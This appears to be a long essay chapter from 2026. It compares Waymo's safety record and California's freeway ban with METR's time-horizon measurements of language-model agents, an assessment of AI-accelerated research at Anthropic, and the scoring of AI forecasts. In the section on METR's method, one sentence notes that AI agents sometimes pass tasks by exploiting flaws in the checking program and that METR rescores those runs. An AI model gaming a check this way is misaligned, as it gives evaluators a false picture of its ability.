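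Waymo employees did most of this work, although journals reviewed their methods and anyone can download the crash data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, so the three researchers read each crash description from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of them had to agree.

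They started with 1,692 records and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They judged 22% of these to be serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

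The judgement is subjective, but only a large error would change the conclusion. At the human crash rate, Waymo would have had about 203 serious crashes. For the true total to be that high, the researchers would have to have missed more than two for every one they found.

The results differ a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, a larger reduction than in Phoenix. The two studies count different crashes, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters more. IIHS used drivers from the whole San Francisco urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but it makes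 its most impressive city result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. For injury crashes in all four cities together, the two studies nearly agree, with reductions of 81% and 82%.

Two other kinds of evidence avoid either police reports or mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require trusting Waymo's mileage figures. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but the results are consistent with an especially large reduction in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

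Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Another objection is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. This answers the objection well for injuries overall, though some of the benefit must still come from empty seats.

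Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum for showing this, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately and includes them with serious injuries. It also says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare crashes on freeways.

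### The freeways open and close

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeways make many trips much faster, particularly to airports, and Urmson's team at Google had considered them simpler than city streets. By autumn 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The first known incidents came in April 2026, when one Waymo car failed to recognize a closure on 11 April and five more did the same on 19 April, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Some cars drove up closed ramps and others entered closed lanes on open freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway rides after further incidents on 18 May. In June it recalled 3,871 cars, by which time there had been at least 13 incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

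The notice gave two causes. Sometimes the software did not recognize the construction zone, and at other times it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For example, a car might move into a closed lane to avoid a truck drifting towards it. These faults need different repairs, because better recognition doesn't stop a car from entering a lane it has already identified as closed.

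Waymo changed the software and began returning to freeways at the end of July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

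On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the earlier restriction and repairs had not solved the problem (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). By the time the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in the other states. To regain permission, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the state has set no date for this.

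Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no repair except to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions but had a collision after something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

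### Closed lanes and the long tail

Construction zones are common enough that an experienced driver has passed hundreds of them, and Urmson had listed them as unsolved in 2012. They are hard for software because each is different. Workers may mark a closure with cones, barrels, flares, a parked truck or an arrow board, while the car's detailed map still shows an open lane.

The failure was rare per mile driven. If Waymo drove about 6 million miles a week in October and early November, it had about one closed-lane incident every 3 million miles. Most of those miles were not on freeways. If a tenth were, there was about one incident per 300,000 freeway miles, still more than most people drive in 20 years.

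The size of the fleet made this a public problem. Eleven incidents in 40 days is one every three or four days. A fleet of 100 cars with the same software and mix of roads would have had one about every five months, and a regulator might have accepted each as a one-off. So the number of incidents could have risen even while Waymo's cars were having fewer per mile. To keep that number constant, a company must halve its rate of incidents per mile each time its mileage doubles.

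The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on one day in April, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars all run nearly the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse every car that follows. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent, so if one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will usually get it right. The constant-failure-rate model assumes that failures are independent, so it underestimates the chance of several on the same night.

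Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. Its record of 95% fewer serious crashes does not conflict with the state's decision, because the crash comparison excludes freeways and, even if it included them, would count only harm that had already happened. Suppose a car that enters a construction zone at speed has a 1% chance of hitting a worker. There would be about a 90% chance that 11 entries injured nobody, but at that pace there would be about 100 entries a year, and on average one would hit a worker.

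School buses have caused a similar problem. Waymo cars in Austin drove improperly near stopped buses, and Mawakana said in February that the company had addressed the fault with new software, though not completely, because every situation with a bus is different. In November federal regulators began examining whether the software had worked, since most of the violations they knew of had happened after the update.

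The earlier simple model of the long tail, in which engineers fix 10,000 types of failure one at a time, is too optimistic because it assumes that a fixed fault stays fixed. "Closed freeway lane" looks like one type of failure, but it has its own long tail of variations, and Waymo's June repair evidently covered only some of them.

### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car requests remote assistance, a person answers its questions or suggests a path. The roboticist Rodney Brooks does not consider cars that get this help self-driving.

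In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, according to Hubbard. That is once every 200 miles, or about four times for every 100 rides. Boss's builders had estimated 18 miles for their car, on a much easier course. Waymo's rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of remote assistance grew in proportion to the miles driven, including those without passengers.

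Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, too few to be secretly driving the fleet.

Waymo's remote assistants are probably not very busy. At the rate of requests in California, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make about 117 requests an hour, or fewer than two for each assistant. If each request took two minutes, an assistant would be idle for most of the hour. Perhaps requests take much longer, or Waymo employs enough people for rush hours and emergencies, when many cars need help at once. In either case, the company could probably add many more cars before it needed to hire assistants in proportion.

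Remote help has limits as a safety measure because a car must detect a problem before it can request help. A car that does not recognize a construction zone will not request help with it. Help can also arrive too late, as it did in Cruise's 2023 crash.

### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. The next month, Elon Musk said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. In March 2026 the service was still only in Austin, and only a limited number of cars ran without a person aboard to intervene, according to Levin. At that time Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week.

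The gap is better evidence about driverless service than about supervised driving, where Tesla's software has kept improving. Tesla builds its own cars, and its factories make more of them in a day than Waymo has in its fleet. For years, this has meant that Tesla could expand much faster than Waymo if it reached the reliability it needs, but it has not yet done so.

Outsiders also have no good way to compare the two companies' safety. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Crash reports are of little use without mileage, because readers can't tell whether ten crashes happened over 100,000 miles, which would be alarming, or over 10 million, which would be excellent.

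China has the only services of comparable size. Baidu, which missed its 2020 date for selling driverless cars, said its Apollo Go taxis were giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had passed that number six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide, two smaller Chinese companies, each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025, and WeRide had begun charging for driverless rides in Abu Dhabi. These figures are about a year old, and the fleets have probably grown since.

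The Chinese services make it less likely that Waymo's success depended on Google's money and a 2009 start. Several companies now run taxis without drivers in other cities, using different software and cheaper cars. Like Waymo, they use lidar and operate in areas they have chosen, so their results don't show whether cameras alone are enough.

### What ride counts reveal about driving skill

According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Waymo's first large crash comparison covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The latest comparison covers 38 times as many miles and found 82% fewer. The cars' injury rate relative to human drivers has hardly changed, so the growth in rides doesn't show that they have become many times better at driving.

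That comparison understates the improvement, because the cars have moved into new cities and better driving can't easily prevent many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead but are still often hit from behind. In California, the rate of collisions of any severity recently fell from about 10 per million miles to 6 in a single quarter. Still, most of the growth in rides since 2023 has come from adding cars and cities to a system that was already safer than the average driver on the streets it used.

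How good that system is depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Waymo's miles between failures |
|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance (California, July to September 2026) | 200 |
| Collision of any severity (California, July to September 2026) | 166,000 |
| Crash with a reported injury (to June 2026) | 1.5 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (to June 2026) | 90 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 450,000. If a forecaster in 2018 had asked when cars would drive 500,000 miles between failures, the answer now would depend on which row's definition of failure was used. Waymo's cars drive more than 500,000 miles between injuries but far fewer between requests for help. Waymo still built a large business, because a car that stops and asks for help is much less dangerous than one that crashes.

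Deployment can also change overnight without any change in how well the cars drive. For example, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on California's freeways on 10 November and were banned from them the next day. The ban is evidence about skill only because of the incidents that led to it, which a smaller fleet might not have revealed for years.

Ride counts are most useful as a minimum estimate of how reliable the cars are. Waymo could not give 51,000 driverless rides a day in California if its cars often failed badly, but this is evidence of reliability only on the roads and in the weather where they already drive. Waymo had an excellent record in San Francisco when it began offering freeway rides, but that record was little help in predicting the problem with the cones.

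## 2019 to 2026: the measured pace of language models and software agents

Driving performance can be measured per mile, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such obvious unit. They write code, answer science questions and solve mathematics problems, and scores on different tests can't be compared directly. METR's time horizon puts many of these tasks on one scale according to how long each takes a skilled person. By that measure, AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, have improved exponentially since 2019 and much faster than Tesla's supervised driving.

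### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a simple fact to work that would take a person more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and each task typically gets about four attempts. METR defines the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the human time is 2 hours.

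The AI then attempts each task six times without help. It runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. METR's staff look for runs in which the AI passed by exploiting a flaw in the checking program, and rescore those runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and h is the AI's time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, an AI with a 2-hour horizon succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of 1-hour tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks.

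A 2-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its odds vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

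METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code would be faster. METR's human times are therefore probably too long for judging whether an AI could replace that employee.

METR's method does not assume that AI improves over time. METR uses release dates only to plot the finished estimates, so the exponential is a pattern in the results.

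### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and possibly every 4 months since 2024, though the second figure was based on only a few models. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The table shows how the estimates changed for five models.

| Model | Released | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Confidence interval on new tasks |
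|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

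The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which makes growth look faster. METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, it was 89 days. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models.

METR says the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different things. This is a weakness, because changing the test shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth even though the models were the same.

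By May 2026 METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI solves nearly every task in the set, the fitted curve depends on a handful of failures, and a few more or fewer can change the estimated horizon by many hours. DARPA's 2005 race had the same limitation, because Stanley finished the course and the result couldn't show how much farther it could have driven.

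METR replaced the chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

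A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in one year and a hundredfold in two, compared with 3.3-fold and elevenfold at 7 months. The 3.6-month figure lies between METR's two January figures, 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024, so it is good evidence that the fast pace continued through 2026, but not that it sped up further.

An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argued that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. A company can increase a small part of its budget very quickly, but a large part can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the argument is sensible and could still prove right in 2027.

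### GPT-5 and the slowdown debate

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people took its modest gains as a sign that language models were leveling off. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous record was 1 hour 50 minutes, held by Grok 4, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

One reply in the thread compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The scenario's accelerating curve implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another commenter pointed out that models were scoring about 75% on a popular programming test, but the scenario required 85% by the end of August.

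These were fair objections to *AI 2027*, but they were weak evidence of a slowdown, because the estimated doubling time depended on which earlier model GPT-5 was compared with. It was about 6.5 months measured from o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and about 3 months measured from Grok 4, released in July.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by summer 2025. GPT-5 fell nearly two doublings short of that. But the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only slightly faster than before, and that even much larger training runs had not produced a big jump.

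In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, 2.1 times GPT-5's. The January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the old tasks had probably made it look weaker than it was. The revision also reduced the ratio between the two models to 1.5. Progress in the last months of 2025 was either unusually fast or slightly slow, depending on which set of tasks we use.

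The people who announced a slowdown in August were nevertheless wrong about the following year. Some who expected steady growth were also too cautious. One was METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts from a month earlier already looked too conservative.

### Uncertain human times

METR's results depend on how long the tasks take people, and METR has few measured times for the longest tasks. In the January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the other 26 had estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had used an expert's estimate for 29% of all 228 tasks, because nobody had finished the task or too few people had succeeded.

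METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, instead allowed for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves changed more. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

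The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects every task by the same factor doesn't change it. If all the tasks take people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one such bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data from METR. If they did, METR's times for long tasks are too short relative to its times for short ones, and AI has improved faster than the chart shows. If the times for the longest tasks should be twice as long, the gap between the new estimates for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would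 grow from 6.5 doublings to 7.5, and the doubling time would be about 13% shorter.

Experts could also err in the other direction, by overestimating how long a person would need for a long task. In either case, a moderate error changes the doubling time by weeks or months. It can't turn 4 months into the 20 months METR found for driving.

### The comparison across nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR tested whether its software tasks were unusual by estimating a time horizon for each of nine existing benchmarks (standard tests) in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The paper remains the most direct comparison between language models and self-driving cars.

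Time horizons grew fastest on science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests and METR's own software tasks. The best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on these tasks, doubling every 2 to 6 months. On a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the doubling time was about 3 months. METR's software result was therefore typical of work that people do mostly by thinking and typing.

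Models did much worse at using a computer through its screen or web pages. Their horizons on those tests were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Some of the problem was inaccurate mouse clicks. OSWorld, which tested AI on operating a desktop computer, found them in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined.

Tesla's supervised driving improved by far the slowest, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Even so, METR found exponential or slightly faster growth everywhere it could measure a trend, and no skill whose growth was clearly slower than exponential.

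The method was rough. Most benchmarks publish only overall scores, so METR often had to assume the 0.6 slope from its own tasks and calculate which horizon would produce the published score. It also lacked human times for several tests. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa built an app and timed himself, getting 24 of 28 right. For programming contests, he used 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on his own times when preparing for job interviews. METR says each result is noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

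The method also doesn't suit every skill. On a test of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for clips under two minutes and 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is meaningless because questions about longer videos aren't necessarily harder. METR left such results out of its comparison.

The choice of tests may have made progress look more uniform than it is. People build benchmarks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and they tend to publish them when AI is about to get better at the skill. METR points out that its sample hardly covers management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. None of the nine tests found a skill improving slowly, but that is weaker evidence of uniform progress if such skills were less likely to be tested.

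### How METR calculated the driving figure

METR used a separate method for Tesla. It took data from the owners' tracker, excluding software versions with few miles. It then used the constant-failure-rate model to convert the distance between disengagements into a time horizon, assuming speeds of 60 mph on highways and 30 mph in cities.

For example, suppose a version goes 100 miles between disengagements in cities and 600 on highways. With equal mileage on both, it averages 171 miles between disengagements. Driving that far at the two assumed speeds takes 4.3 hours, and multiplying by 0.69 gives a horizon of 3 hours.

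The result depends on the tracker's volunteers and their habits, which is one reason to doubt it. METR considers the absence of Waymo a bigger problem, since Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data METR needs. In every other field, METR based its trend on the best model available at each date, but for driving it had to use Tesla.

The available data for other cars suggest a faster pace. Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement reports to California gave doubling times of roughly 11 to 21 months, and Tesla's own tracker, with version 14 included, gives about 12 months. METR's 20 months may therefore understate how fast self-driving is improving, but even the fastest of these rates would have to triple to match software agents.

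The driving horizon also measures a different ability. METR does not count solving a thousand 1-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be divided among a thousand people. It wants tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a program where each repair reveals another fault. A 10-hour drive is closer to the thousand problems. What the car does in the ninth hour barely depends on what it did in the second, so its horizon mostly measures how rarely it makes a mistake. A software agent can also lengthen its horizon by planning better or by noticing and repairing its mistakes.

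### Horizons at 80% and 99%

A driverless service could not operate with a 50% chance of finishing each trip. Under Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, an AI agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% one by a factor of

ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) = 3.1

and the same calculation for 99% gives 69. METR's March 2025 paper measured a gap of about 5 times between the 50% and 80% horizons, and GPT-5's first estimates, 137 and 25 minutes, are 5.5 times apart. METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 5.0. The curves differ even more at 99%, as a model with GPT-5's original horizon shows:

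| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 41 seconds |

The measured gap at 80% favors the logistic curve, and it fits Ord's later finding that agents fail at a higher rate early in a task. If the curve is also right at 99%, AI agents are about three times less dependable on short tasks than the half-life model implies. But nobody has measured a 99% horizon well. METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable, because even a perfect AI can't score 99% if the checking program is wrong on one task in fifty.

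METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. GPT-5 fits this pattern, as both of its horizons were about a quarter longer than the previous records. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon takes 22 months to grow by a factor of 69 and reach the starting length of the 50% horizon. With the logistic curve's factor of about 200, it takes 28 months. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, even growth by a factor of 69 takes ten years.

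### The assessment at Anthropic

Time horizons up to November 2026 came from models that METR could test and publish results for. From August to October, a small METR team also worked inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

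METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main published evidence on acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

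The result also depends on models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast when GPT-5 came out.

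Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves because companies use more computing and researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one unit, researchers must contribute three times as much as before to raise the total from two units to four.

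Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labor. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after adjusting for the easiest ideas being found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times. The rough agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly and the model's assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Kwa's more cautious argument, based on how much code Anthropic's staff were merging by July, supported only a speed-up of more than 2 times for individual researchers.

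METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important parts of the assessment. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, the redacted parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it acknowledged that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

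The assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement because METR saw the internal data and published its doubts. But from the public evidence alone, a reader can conclude that progress at Anthropic probably accelerated, but can tell little about how much or why.

### Tasks that are hard to score

Nearly all these measurements use tasks whose results a program can check quickly. Companies can also use reinforcement learning to train models on these tasks, because the checking program supplies the reward. The tests therefore tend to measure what companies find easiest to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check skills may not have sped up.

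Passing an automatic check is also easier than doing work that people want. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

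METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

METR's ratings of models at designing tests had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's own staff would use. The ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

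For work that requires judgement, the missing doubling time matters more than the size of the gap with programming. Suppose AI's horizon on such work is 50 times shorter than on programming. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's programming level in about 20 months. If it doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's self-driving horizon did in METR's estimate, the same improvement will take more than nine years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

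## 2016 to 2026: how forecasts of AI have scored

In the 2010s, well-known forecasts about self-driving cars and medical AI mostly predicted too much progress too soon, while in 2025 most forecasts about language models predicted too little. Both findings depend on which forecasts we count and how we score them.

### What a fair score needs

To score a forecast, we need a stated event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. The companies that promised driverless cars usually gave a date but rarely a probability or a rule.

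The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five.

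The Brier score also doesn't show whether an event came sooner or later than expected. The wording of a forecast can also hide this, because some forecasts can be wrong in only one direction. Car companies mostly promised things "by" a certain year, and those forecasts could only turn out too optimistic. Rodney Brooks mostly wrote "no earlier than" a certain year, which is wrong only if the event comes before then, so those forecasts could only turn out too pessimistic. They also count as correct if the event never happens.

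### Brooks's predictions about driving

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 must have thought him very pessimistic.

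His score on driverless taxis depends on whether a car still counts as driverless if it can ask a person for help.

| Driverless taxis | No earlier than | If remote assistance disqualifies a service | If Waymo counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right | Right, unless Waymo's earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs counts |
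| In ten major US cities | 2025 | Right | Right; Waymo reached ten in March 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Very probably right; Waymo had reached 15 cities by October 2026 |
| In one major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the service area | 2032 | Still open | Wrong by about eight years |
| On every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Still open | Still open |

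Brooks argues that companies in 2018 promised cars that needed no human help, and that Waymo has delivered something less. He has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but are not what people were promised. He adds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so even leaving aside the remote staff, it doesn't fully match an ordinary taxi.

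A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports his view that the remote staff matter. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. So many sent requests at once that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service in the area.

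But the SAE standard allows remote assistance at Level 4, as long as the car does the driving. Brooks also thought the cars needed help every few miles, while Waymo later reported in California filings that they needed it once every 200 miles. A fair rule would probably count Waymo. Brooks then has one clear, large miss, since he predicted at least 14 years for something that took about six. He still did much better than the executives who had promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021.

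In mid-2026, Brooks settled seven predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, three of them about cars. He relaxed his definition for the prediction about 50 cities and counted Waymo, because he thought he would be right anyway. He did not relax it for the 2032 prediction, which he would then have had to mark as wrong.

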